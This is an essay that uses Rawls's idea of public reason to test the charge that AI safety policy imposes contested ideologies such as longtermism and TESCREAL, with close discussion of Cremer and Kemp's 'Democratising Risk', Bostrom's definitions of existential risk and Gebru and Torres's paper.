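# The charge that AI safety rests on a contested ideology

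## What the charge means and how to test it

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Part of it addresses the possibility that AI could lead to human extinction. Critics say this part rests on a contested belief system, made up of longtermism, the rationalist movement, transhumanism and related views, that only a minority holds. They argue that governments building policy on it impose that minority's values on everyone. Defenders reply that people of many worldviews share the concern about extinction, and that the case for acting on it does not depend on any of those beliefs.

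The charge resembles an old complaint. Citizens of free countries disagree about God and about how to live, and they object when the state enforces one side's answer. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) developed an influential account of when that objection succeeds. He set it out at book length in *Political Liberalism* (1993; expanded edition 2005). In a 1998 letter printed in the expanded edition, he called a later essay, *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), "by far the best statement" he had written on the subject. We can use that essay's terms to state the charge against AI safety precisely enough to check it.

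### Comprehensive doctrines

Rawls begins by observing that, in a free society, people who think carefully and in good faith still arrive at conflicting religious, philosophical and moral outlooks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Reason*, virtually all philosophers in this tradition assume that such "reasonable disagreement" comes from the normal working of human reason, and that irrationality, prejudice and self-interest do not fully explain it. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), Rawls adds that only the oppressive use of state power could keep a whole society agreed on one outlook.

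Rawls calls such an outlook a comprehensive doctrine. A moral view is general when it applies to a wide range of subjects. It is comprehensive when it includes ideas of what is valuable in life, and ideals of character, that are meant to guide much of what a person does. A fully comprehensive doctrine covers all recognised values and virtues in one fairly precise system. The usual example is a religion whose central moral code governs a believer's whole life. A partially comprehensive doctrine includes some nonpolitical values and connects them loosely. Mittiga (2016), in *Pluralist Partially Comprehensive Doctrines, Moral Motivation, and the Problem of Stability*, illustrates it with Lawrence, an imaginary father, citizen and religious believer. Lawrence applies compassion and piety to religious matters and political principles to public debate. He has no overarching rule for when these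 values conflict, so he weighs each case separately. Rawls thought that most people's views are closer to Lawrence's than to a fully comprehensive doctrine.

A comprehensive doctrine can be secular. Rawls counted utilitarianism and Marxism as comprehensive. He also included the liberalism of Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill, because both men based their politics on an ideal of how a person should live. In the 1997 essay, he discussed the secular argument that homosexual relations are degrading and that the state may therefore punish them, and he treated it exactly as he would a religious argument. Advocates of AI safety therefore cannot answer the charge by pointing out that their beliefs are secular.

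A view can be comprehensive and still be true. Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, gives the example of Pope Boniface VIII's declaration in 1302 that there is no salvation outside the Church. A political liberal can answer that it would be unreasonable to enforce this claim with state power, which belongs equally to citizens who reject it, without judging whether the claim is true. The same restraint applies to one's own convictions, so a person may be sure that the far future matters more than anything else and still think it wrong to make law on that basis. Refuting longtermism does not by itself show whether a given AI law is legitimate.

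### What makes a law legitimate

Rawls argued that political power is coercive and belongs to all citizens equally. He concluded that, at least on constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, a government may use that power only in ways that one can reasonably expect all citizens to endorse. He called this the liberal principle of legitimacy. In the 1997 essay he restated it as a requirement on the person who holds power, who must sincerely believe that her reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept them. It is not enough that they understand her reasons, since, as Rawls remarked, the theologian Michael Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake.

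Public reason is reasoning that meets this standard. It draws on political values, and Rawls took examples from the preamble to the United States Constitution, including justice, the common defence, the general welfare and the blessings of liberty "for ourselves and our posterity". Posterity matters to this dispute because Rawls regarded political society as continuing in perpetuity and having to maintain itself across generations, so wanting society to survive is not in itself sectarian. Wanting its members not to be killed is not sectarian either. Disagreement starts when an argument asks for more, for instance that the state should give great weight to the happiness of vast numbers of people who may never exist.

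Meeting the standard takes more than being right, but it does not require every citizen to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Justification* describes the usual test as what people have reason to believe and value, not what they happen to believe and value. An opinion poll therefore cannot settle whether an AI law is legitimate.

Some people think fundamental political questions should be decided by the best argument, all truths considered, and Rawls conceded that they would have no use for public reason. A critic who thinks this way has to show that the beliefs behind AI safety are false, rather than that they are contested.

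The standard has limits that help the defenders. Rawls applied it to judges, officials, legislators and candidates for office, but not to the media or to what he called the background culture of universities, churches and associations. A philosopher who publishes a paper on the value of the next million years doesn't violate public reason, and neither does a blogger who worries about AI on the same grounds. The duty applies only when someone who holds or seeks office defends a coercive law.

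He also confined it to constitutional essentials, such as basic rights and the structure of government, and to matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of income and wealth. On other questions he let citizens and legislators vote according to their doctrines. If that is the right boundary, a law that makes AI developers report accidents may lie outside public reason, and the charge would not apply to it. For the charge to apply, the critics need either a wider boundary or a policy that affects basic liberties or basic justice. There is a respectable case for the wider boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that almost everything a government does affects rights or the distribution of resources at least indirectly, and raises the question of why citizens should owe one another shared reasons for some uses of power and not for others. It seems fairer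 to grant the critics this point and examine AI policy as though the standard covered all of it.

Even within its scope, the standard allows citizens to bring a reasonable comprehensive doctrine, religious or philosophical, into political discussion at any time, provided that in due course they also give proper political reasons sufficient to support whatever they used the doctrine to support. Rawls called this the proviso. His examples were the Abolitionists and the civil rights movement. Both used plainly religious language, and their demands also followed from basic constitutional values. Rawls insisted on good faith but left some details open, such as whether the political reasons must come on the same day or may come later, and who has to give them. To be sufficient, the political reasons must support the whole policy by themselves, so a politician who mentions public safety in passing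 before asking for something far larger has not met the proviso.

Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for cases where people with different doctrines each support the same political conception of justice from within their own view. In his model case, a religious believer accepts the basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration, a follower of Kant or Mill accepts them because of a philosophical ideal of the person, and someone with no system accepts them because the political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Each party would keep its commitment even if it came to dominate, unlike Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, who tolerated each other only while neither could win. The parties also agree on principles for a society's main institutions. A varied group that backs a single measure on AI has reached a more modest agreement, but its variety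 is still some evidence that support for the measure does not depend on one doctrine.

### Which of the beliefs are doctrines

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future matter most in many of the choices we face now. Transhumanists think it is good to use technology to change human nature and explore posthuman ways of living. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, so adding happy lives makes the world better. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and it is an important funder of AI safety work. The rationalist community is the movement around the website LessWrong and related blogs, where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared.

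These differ considerably in how well they fit Rawls's definition. Total utilitarianism fits best. Rawls described utilitarianism as comprehensive by nature unless someone expressly restricts it, because its one principle applies to everything from personal relations to the law of nations. Transhumanism contains an ideal of what human life should become, which makes it at least partially comprehensive, but it offers little guidance on friendship or honesty. Longtermism alone is a single moral claim about priorities, and a Catholic or a Kantian could accept it without changing much else in their outlook. Strong longtermism applies to more choices but still needs another theory to specify which futures are good. Effective altruism and the rationalist community are groups of people with shared habits and aims. Some members build their careers and donations around those aims, and for them the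 movement may work much like a partial doctrine.

The combination of total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism does come close to what Rawls had in mind. Total utilitarianism supplies a measure of value, strong longtermism locates most of that value in the far future, and transhumanism describes what a good future would contain. Someone who holds all three has an account of what is worth wanting and how to act on it across most of life. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have criticised this trio as the "techno-utopian approach", and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres put a longer list of seven ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. Whether many people hold the combination, and whether anyone's case for a policy uses it, are separate questions.

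Defenders would be mistaken to rely much on the finding that longtermism alone is too small to be a doctrine. Rawls barred arguments that go straight from a comprehensive doctrine "or a part thereof" to a policy, and a contested moral claim does not become a public reason just because it is less than a full doctrine. Critics can drop the word "ideology" and keep the substance of their complaint.

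### Three versions of the charge

The charge can be about people, about concepts or about arguments, and much depends on which one a critic has in mind.

As a charge about people, the claim is that the researchers, donors and campaigners behind AI safety believe the doctrine. Even if they all do, that does not by itself discredit their public arguments, just as the Abolitionists' religious beliefs did not discredit theirs. Rawls defined public justification as argument addressed to others, from premises they could reasonably accept to conclusions they could reasonably accept. The speaker's private convictions are not among those premises. Rawls considered the worry that political values might be "puppets manipulated from behind the scenes by comprehensive doctrines". He answered that the only sign of distortion is an unreasonable ordering of political values, which can be found by examining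 the ordering. The advocates' beliefs are still a good reason to read their work with care. Their money may be a further problem, since Rawls thought that large contributions from organised interests distort public deliberation, but that objection would be just as strong whatever the donors believed.

A charge about concepts is harder to dismiss. The term "existential risk" has a narrow sense, human extinction, and a wider one, due to Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, which adds the permanent loss of humanity's potential. What counts as potential depends on what one values. If people lived well for a million years but never became posthuman, a transhumanist might see a tragic loss, while many others would see nothing wrong. If an expert estimates existential risk in the wider sense and a legislator reads the figure as the chance that everyone dies, a law based on it rests on a contested value that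 the legislator mistook for a fact. This matters for public justification because the citizens bound by the law never had the chance to accept or reject that value.

In the version about arguments, critics claim that the policy follows only if one accepts the doctrine. Imagine a burdensome restriction on AI whose benefits outweigh its burdens only if an analyst counts the well-being of trillions of possible future people. That analysis gives a citizen who rejects total utilitarianism no reason to obey the restriction. If the benefits outweigh the burdens even when the analyst counts only people alive today, she does have a reason, whatever the analyst thinks about future people.

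### The removal test

To test the charge about arguments, one can write an argument out as premises and a conclusion, remove the premises that belong to the contested doctrine, and see whether the rest still justify the same policy at the same strength. In this removal test, removing a premise means no longer relying on it, without asserting its opposite. This is in the spirit of what Rawls called the method of avoidance, which is to neither assert nor deny religious and philosophical views, as far as possible.

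A Sabbath law shows how the test works. Suppose a town council proposes to close all shops on Sunday. One councillor argues that God commanded a day of rest and that the law should uphold God's commands. Without those premises, the argument gives no reason to close the shops. A second councillor argues that shop workers cannot easily refuse a seven-day week when their employers compete on opening hours, that unbroken work damages their health and their family lives, and that the law may protect them here as it does against other bad working conditions. Her argument passes the test because none of its premises refers to God, and townspeople of any faith or none could accept them all.

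It does not, however, support everything the first councillor wanted, so only a narrower law passes the test. Workers' health is a reason to give each employee one free day in seven. To show that everyone should have the same day, she must add that families and friends can only meet if their free days coincide. To justify choosing Sunday, she must also show that most of the town already keeps it free. That habit has a religious origin, but anyone can confirm that it exists. Her argument does not apply to an owner who works alone in her own shop, and it gives no reason to ban football. It even suggests an exemption for the Jewish shopkeeper who already closes on Saturday and would otherwise lose two days' trade.

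The doctrine can also be easy to miss. A third councillor might argue, with no reference to religion, that a life of constant buying and selling is unworthy of a human being and that the town should make its citizens contemplate higher things. His argument is secular, but it still collapses without its doctrine about how people should live. Or the council might adopt the workers' argument but copy the list of forbidden work in its definitions clause from scripture. Striking only the sentences about God would leave that list in place. For the same reason, anyone testing an AI policy has to examine what terms such as "existential risk" mean in it and strike the contested values they contain.

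Suppose the first councillor gives the second one's speech, although he does not care about shop workers. He has not argued in good faith, as Rawls required. But everyone else can still use the argument, and his motive does not make the law unjustifiable.

An argument can pass this test and still be unsound. The shop workers might prefer to earn Sunday wages, or a cap on weekly hours might protect them with less burden on everyone. If so, the second councillor has made a weak argument for a bad law, and her opponents can defeat it with evidence about pay and working hours, without mentioning anyone's religion.

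## "Democratising Risk" and the values behind the study of existential risk

The most careful statement of the charge about concepts, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Both wanted more research on human extinction, but they objected that the field's founders had built one moral outlook into its basic vocabulary. Cremer and Kemp (2024) revised the paper as a book chapter under the same title and left this part of the argument almost unchanged.

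### The three pillars

In Cremer and Kemp's account, the three pillars of the techno-utopian approach support one another. Transhumanism and total utilitarianism together lead to the claim that a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous well-being, much of it in posthuman lives longer and richer than ours. Failing to reach such a future, or losing the ability to reach it, is then an existential catastrophe. Strong longtermism adds an overwhelming duty to prevent such a catastrophe, by exceptional actions if necessary.

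Estimates of how many future lives are possible depend heavily on transhumanist assumptions. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate by Jason Matheny that 10¹⁶ people could still come to exist if humanity stays on Earth. They compare it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ conscious beings per century, which assumes that our descendants settle space and turn celestial bodies into computers that run simulated minds. Someone who doubts that a simulated mind is conscious, or that creating one does any good, has no reason to use the larger figure.

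Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that real authors match to varying degrees. They compare it to capitalism, which we can discuss in general even though capitalist countries differ. This is a fair way to describe a school of thought, but it means we can't assume that a particular author or policy relies on any of the three pillars without checking.

### Bostrom's definitions

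The pillars entered the field through Bostrom's definitions. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the possible disasters into four kinds:

- A bang is a relatively sudden extinction.
- In a crunch, human life continues but humanity never becomes posthuman.
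- In a shriek, posthumans arise but realise only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

Only a bang simply means that everyone dies. Bostrom's examples of a crunch include a world government, dominated by a religious or ecological movement, that permanently stops technological progress. Another is "technological arrest", in which the move to a posthuman world proves too difficult, which could happen without anyone having to die early or live badly.

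Artificial intelligence appears under two of the headings. A badly programmed superintelligence could kill everyone, which would be a bang, or a flawed one could take over and pursue the wrong goals, which would be a shriek. A single estimate of "existential risk from AI" may therefore combine the chance of mass death with the chance of a future that falls short of some ideal.

Two definitions in Bostrom's 2002 paper are also in tension. He explained "terminal" risks in terms of people losing their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. By that standard, people who never wanted to become posthuman lose nothing if they remain human, but his definition of a crunch makes no exception for them.

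Cremer and Kemp report that Bostrom refined the definition in a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He changed its second half to the permanent and drastic destruction of life's "potential for desirable future development". He tied this to technological maturity, meaning capabilities that allow the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Under the new typology, humanity can suffer an existential catastrophe by dying out before maturity, by never reaching it (for example, by "plateauing"), by reaching it in an irredeemably flawed way, or by ruining itself afterwards.

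### A peaceful society that counts as a catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's definitions count both of these futures as existential catastrophes: one in which a nuclear war kills everyone, and one in which people live sustainably and on equal terms for the next billion years but make no major technological progress. They think most people would find it odd to treat the two as morally equivalent. The oddity is easier to see when existential catastrophe is compared with two narrower concepts, human extinction and mass death, for which some researchers use a threshold of 10% of humanity.

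| Outcome | Extinction? | Mass death? | Existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A pandemic kills a third of humanity and the survivors rebuild | No | Yes | No |
| People live well for a billion years without major new technology | No | No | Yes |

Bostrom wrote that endurable disasters, which would include the pandemic, can still be very serious. But he also wrote that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst past catastrophes were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

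The choice of concept can reverse a policy. In a hypothetical case, a government must decide whether to permit a dangerous technology. If it does, there is a 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance that humanity reaches technological maturity in good condition. If it bans the technology permanently, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 99% chance of the peaceful plateau. An official who wants to minimise the risk of extinction or of mass death chooses the ban. One who wants to minimise existential risk in Bostrom's sense permits the technology, because under the ban humanity either dies out or stays on the plateau, and Bostrom counts both as existential catastrophes.

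Two outcomes can belong to one category without being equally bad, and an analyst could avoid the problem by ranking every outcome separately. But Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, which says to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Anyone who follows that rule treats the peaceful plateau as no better than extinction.

Bostrom said a crunch seemed much less likely than a bang and should not dominate our thinking, so most of the dangers he ranked highest would kill people and count as existential risks under anyone's definition. The wide definition matters more when governments consider slowing or stopping a technology, because doing so could lead to a lasting plateau.

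Someone might also defend technological progress without appealing to posthuman life. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), for an estimate that natural hazards carry a 0 to 0.05% risk of extinction per century. At the highest estimate, a society with no protection could expect to last about 200,000 years, far short of a billion. Ord concludes that giving up further technology would ensure our destruction. Cremer and Kemp reply that people could develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without developing every other technology. If they are right, the argument from natural hazards supports planetary defence but gives no reason to build posthumans.

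### Definitions that leave the values blank

Later definitions do not mention technological maturity. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He deliberately does not specify what that potential is, so a Catholic, a transhumanist and a Buddhist could all accept the definition. He argues that humanity should first make itself safe and then work out together what it wants, in a process he calls the Long Reflection.

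Cremer and Kemp doubt that the Long Reflection solves the problem, because it is supposed to come after the threats to humanity's potential have gone, and nobody can list those threats without some idea of what the potential is. They also note that Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, although someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not see it as one. They argue that a value is easier to reject when an author states it, because readers may not notice one left implicit.

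It seems to me right to separate two problems in this objection, and only one of them is serious for public policy.

Lacking a full account of humanity's potential does little harm when the threat is extinction, which Cremer and Kemp themselves accept most people would want to avoid. The serious problem is that readers mistake existential risk for extinction risk. Cremer and Kemp note that journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

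People sympathetic to the field have made the same distinction. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Existential risk is badly named*, separates extinction risks from "stagnation risks". Its author argues that preventing extinction would be a priority on most ethical views, while the importance of preventing stagnation depends much more on one's ethics. People in the field have also used the term "existential risk" narrowly. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the emerging-technology think tank IEET, cites the website of Kemp's own Cambridge centre, which defined an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species".

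### How unrepresentative are the values?

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold the techno-utopian outlook, and they mainly cite two surveys. In a survey of philosophers that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Only some consequentialists are utilitarians, and fewer still are total utilitarians. The World Transhumanist Association's 2007 survey of its members drew 760 responses. Of the respondents, 90% were male, and the median age was in the early thirties.

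The philosophers' survey shows that experts disagree about moral theory, but it does not show what the public thinks, and a share below a quarter does not mean that some rival theory is more popular. The transhumanist survey is more limited because it covers only members of one association almost twenty years ago, and plenty of people accept an idea without joining a society devoted to it. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept transhumanist premises. They call the combined outlook "likely" rare, which is a reasonable guess, since a person has to accept all three pillars to hold it.

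On legitimacy, the critics need to show less than this, because Rawls's standard does not depend on how many people hold a doctrine. Disagreement among careful philosophers is already good evidence that people can reasonably reject total utilitarianism.

Surveys can provide more evidence about whether ordinary people care about extinction and future lives. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied lay judgements about human extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). According to Cremer and Kemp, these judgements overlapped with the experts' arguments in some contexts, but the result depended heavily on how the researchers framed the question. Caviola and colleagues later found that support for adding future people also varied with context. Because the answers change with the wording, a critic cannot use them to show that the public rejects the experts' view.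 A defender who says that people agree once they consider the long term has to explain why that prompt reveals their real opinion rather than steering their answers.

### Response risk

Values matter in practice because precautions can also do harm. Cremer and Kemp call this danger "response risk", an idea they take from climate science, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change includes responses among the things that determine a risk. Their main worry is emergency power. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its provisions came to support a large surveillance network. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the country to let the president alone order a launch. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters by Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who found more deaths where executives used more emergency provisions,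 after controlling for the severity and size of the disaster. This is a correlation, and natural disasters are an imperfect guide to AI, but it counts against the assumption that drastic powers at least save lives.

The examples closest to the field come from Bostrom's work. In the 2002 paper, he imagined that plans for self-replicating machines able to destroy the biosphere were circulating before anyone had a defence. He thought that most states would accept controls and that the others should face persuasion, then force if that failed, even if they had attacked nobody. He added that the intervention should go no further than necessary and that compensation might be appropriate. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he considered constant surveillance of everyone to protect against technologies that would destroy civilisation by default. Some readers treat this as a thought experiment.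 Cremer and Kemp answer that he published it in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications.

The case for pre-emptive force rests on the premise that everyone will otherwise die. It does not need transhumanism or concern for future people, so it passes the removal test. Anyone who finds it alarming has to dispute the facts or defend limits on what a state may do to save its citizens. Any credible claim about extinction carries response risk, whatever the values of the person who makes it.

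Strong longtermism does raise the danger, because it removes the limit on how much harm can be justified. If only the roughly eight billion people alive today count, a measure that killed a billion people would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 12.5 percentage points to save as many lives as it took. If there is also a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will exist in the future, a figure that Cremer and Kemp quote from Bostrom, a reduction of one part in 10⁴³ would be enough. No one could measure such a small reduction, so almost any atrocity could seem justified to someone who trusted the calculation. Cremer and Kemp fear that others could use the reasoning this way, as Stalin used Marx's, though they do not accuse most people in the field of wanting this.

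They also describe a response risk in the opposite direction. Ord ranked AI as the largest contributor to existential risk over the next century, yet in *The Precipice* he recommended research on making advanced AI safe over delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp suspect that the techno-utopian outlook is part of the reason, because anyone who sees technological maturity as humanity's goal will count a lasting halt as a catastrophe. They observe that the same field is often willing to stop dangerous biological research, which has no comparable place in the techno-utopian vision. If they are right, the contested values have made AI policy too permissive, and removing those values would not necessarily weaken the case for restricting AI.

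### The proposed remedies

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field's work into four subjects. Extinction ethics would examine whether and why human extinction is bad. Existential ethics would examine which forms of society are good, now and in the distant future. The other two, catastrophic risks and extinction risks, would cover the causes and probabilities of global disasters and of extinction. A researcher could then estimate the chance that an engineered virus kills everyone without first deciding whether humanity should settle other galaxies.

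This proposal does the most to answer the charge about concepts. A legislator given an estimate of extinction risk can weigh it using political values that citizens share, without having to trust anyone's idea of human potential. Cremer and Kemp concede that researchers must still judge which dangers to study and how much speculation to allow. They ask researchers to state those assumptions openly.

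"Democratising Risk" also calls for more varied methods. Many texts on existential risk consider hazards such as asteroids, pandemics and AI one by one, and assess whether each could kill everyone. Disaster researchers also study how exposed people are, how vulnerable their institutions are, and how one failure leads to another. For example, a moderate volcanic eruption could do great damage if it struck critical infrastructure. Under this broader approach, climate change might matter a great deal to extinction risk even if it could not cause extinction alone.

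The most ambitious remedy in "Democratising Risk" is to have citizens' assemblies deliberate on policies to reduce risk and a wider public approve them. The paper argues partly that diverse groups make better decisions, citing mathematical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page and Hélène Landemore's extension of it to democracy. It also predicts that voters would block extreme measures, since they would be among the victims. These are reasonable grounds for consulting the public on how much risk to accept, but they do not guarantee legitimacy in Rawls's sense, because an assembly could vote for a law on purely religious grounds. An assembly would help most if its members had to give one another reasons that people of other outlooks could accept.

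### Replies from the field

Defenders have replied that many moral views lead to similar priorities. For example, someone might want a population of eight billion ordinary, unmodified people to live happily on Earth for the next 100,000 years, and give each future person 1% of the weight of a person alive today. If people live for 80 years, about ten trillion would live in that period. Even at 1%, they would together count for more than twelve times as much as the present population. This person rejects transhumanism and discounts the future steeply but still has a strong reason to prevent extinction.

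The example refutes the claim that the field's priorities depend on posthumans or astronomical numbers. But it still assumes that people who do not yet exist, and may never exist, have moral weight, so it does not settle what someone who rejects that assumption should conclude. Their conclusion would depend largely on how likely extinction is in the near future and how much it would cost to prevent.

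Another reply is that a research field need not reflect public opinion. People who care unusually strongly about a subject tend to study it, and a society can gain when groups with different values specialise in different problems. Rawls's account supports this reply for research, since he did not apply public reason to universities. But the reply becomes weaker as researchers gain influence over policy. Cremer and Kemp point out that a report by the United Nations Secretary-General refers to existential risks and that a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has brought the field's advice into the British government. Defenders answer that democratic policymaking already involves many other groups, but this is a fair answer only if those groups can see which values lie behind the advice.

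Some defenders also think that disagreement about facts explains more of the dispute over risk than disagreement about values or definitions. Two people who both want to prevent extinction may put the chance of it from AI at 1% and at 30%, and a better definition will not resolve that difference. The argument over halting technology is also more about facts than values. Bostrom wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. Cremer and Kemp reply that states have restrained themselves before, citing the 1976 convention against the military use of weather modification. Evidence about treaties and enforcement could change minds on either side, whatever people there believe about posthumans. The defenders have not measured how much of the disagreement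 is factual, but for AI the factual part is plainly large.

Cremer and Kemp answer the first reply by arguing that people can care about extinction without accepting strong longtermism. A person may think we owe it to our ancestors or descendants to keep humanity going, and still deny that most of what matters lies in the far future. Cremer and Kemp cite several philosophers who give other reasons why extinction would be bad. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that it would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born. Johann Frick holds that humanity has a value of its own, which gives us reason to preserve it but no reason to create as many people as possible. None of these views supports sacrificing present people for tiny improvements in the odds of a vast posthuman future.

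Given this distinction, defenders cannot use wide agreement that extinction would be bad as evidence of wide support for longtermism. The distinction also limits the critics' argument. If people can oppose extinction for many reasons, a policy that aims only to prevent it, and requires only sacrifices those reasons can justify, does not impose the techno-utopian approach on anyone.

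## The TESCREAL paper and the claim of a single bundle of ideologies

Cremer and Kemp wanted the study of human extinction to continue under better definitions. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think the more basic problem is the movement that produced much of that research. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, subtitled "Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Gebru is a computer scientist who works on algorithmic bias and founded the research institute DAIR to counter the influence of large technology companies. Torres is a philosopher and a historian of ideas about extinction who belonged to the longtermist movement for years before turning against it.

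Critics of AI safety now use the acronym TESCREAL against people who warn of extinction, but Gebru and Torres wrote mainly about the companies and researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence.

### The race to build AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a label for a system that could match or exceed people across most kinds of mental work, but its builders disagree about what it would be. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a summary keyed to the paper's sections, lists several definitions. OpenAI's charter describes highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, described a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings, which OpenAI's definition does not require.

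Gebru and Torres object to this on engineering grounds. They argue in the paper's abstract that nobody can appropriately test an undefined system for safety. An engineer testing a train's brakes, by contrast, knows which speeds, loads and weather they must cope with, and can check each one. One of the paper's examples of an undefined system is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems, among other things. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days, during which users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism.

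Gebru and Torres urge researchers to return to well-scoped systems, built for a stated task that evaluators can test. They also think the pursuit of general systems takes funding away from such work. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a company that makes translation software for Ethiopian languages, reported that investors had walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete. But according to Gebru and Torres, the large models perform poorly in those languages.

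This recommendation does not depend on the history of eugenics, and someone who has never heard of transhumanism can still ask why companies may sell a product that no one knows how to test. The argument may still be too strong. Evaluators can check whether a general model will help someone make a pathogen even if they cannot list everything else it might do, and a general-purpose computer has no single job either. But a computer follows an exact specification and a language model does not, so Gebru and Torres have at least shown that passing a few tests is weak assurance that a model is safe.

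The paper's recommended rule against building systems without a defined purpose would also stop AGI, and some of the people the paper criticises want AGI stopped. For anyone who thinks AGI might kill everyone, the rule is a safety policy.

### Seven names for one bundle

Gebru and Torres attribute the pursuit of AGI to the beliefs of the people who set its goals and fund it. They do not claim that everyone working on AI holds these beliefs. Globaia adds that many researchers have never heard of these beliefs.

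| Component | Central idea | Where it took shape |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to transcend human limits and become posthuman | Julian Huxley's 1957 essay; the World Transhumanist Association (1998) |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and vitality should expand without limit, steered by free markets | The Extropy Institute (1988) |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will cause an abrupt break in human history | The Singularity Institute (2000); Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) |
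| Cosmism | Posthumans should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | LessWrong (2009) |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism (2011) |
| Longtermism | Shaping the far future is a key moral priority | Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019) |

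Torres explained the acronym's origin in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a live discussion with Gebru. While drafting the paper, they repeatedly had to list the same people's affiliations. Nick Bostrom, for instance, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the extropian movement and expected the singularity. He was a close colleague of Goertzel, had ties to the rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped found longtermism. Such lists made the draft unmanageable, so they coined the acronym to replace them. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and longtermism its "galaxy brain", because longtermism combines the others' themes into one view of what the future should be.

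The abbreviation stands for one man's memberships, which alone do not show that the seven ideologies form a whole. Gebru and Torres give further reasons for grouping them. Several of the ideologies grew out of earlier ones, and the same people founded and funded them. Torres also argues that their adherents picture the same ideal future, in which our descendants become digital, settle space, vastly increase their intelligence and live indefinitely. Gebru adds that all seven involve maximising some quantity of value. Torres concedes that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist without being a utilitarian, but says that utilitarianism has been hugely influential among these groups.

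The seven parts of the TESCREAL bundle are different kinds of thing. Some are communities or moral outlooks, but singularitarianism is largely a forecast. The writer Ozy Brennan defines it in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future. That belief may be wrong, but evidence about machines is relevant to it regardless of a person's values.

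This matters for the removal test, which removes contested values from an argument but keeps its factual claims. If a critic removed the whole bundle from an argument about dangerous AI, the forecast of powerful AI would go too. Almost no such argument works without that forecast, so the argument's failure would not be evidence about anyone's ideology.

### From Galton to the transhumanists

Gebru and Torres claim that the TESCREAL ideologies descend from the ideas of the English scientist Francis Galton. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he argued that people inherit their abilities and that judicious marriages over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Governments later turned the idea into coercion. From 1909 to 1979, California sterilised people whom officials judged unfit, and Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a template.

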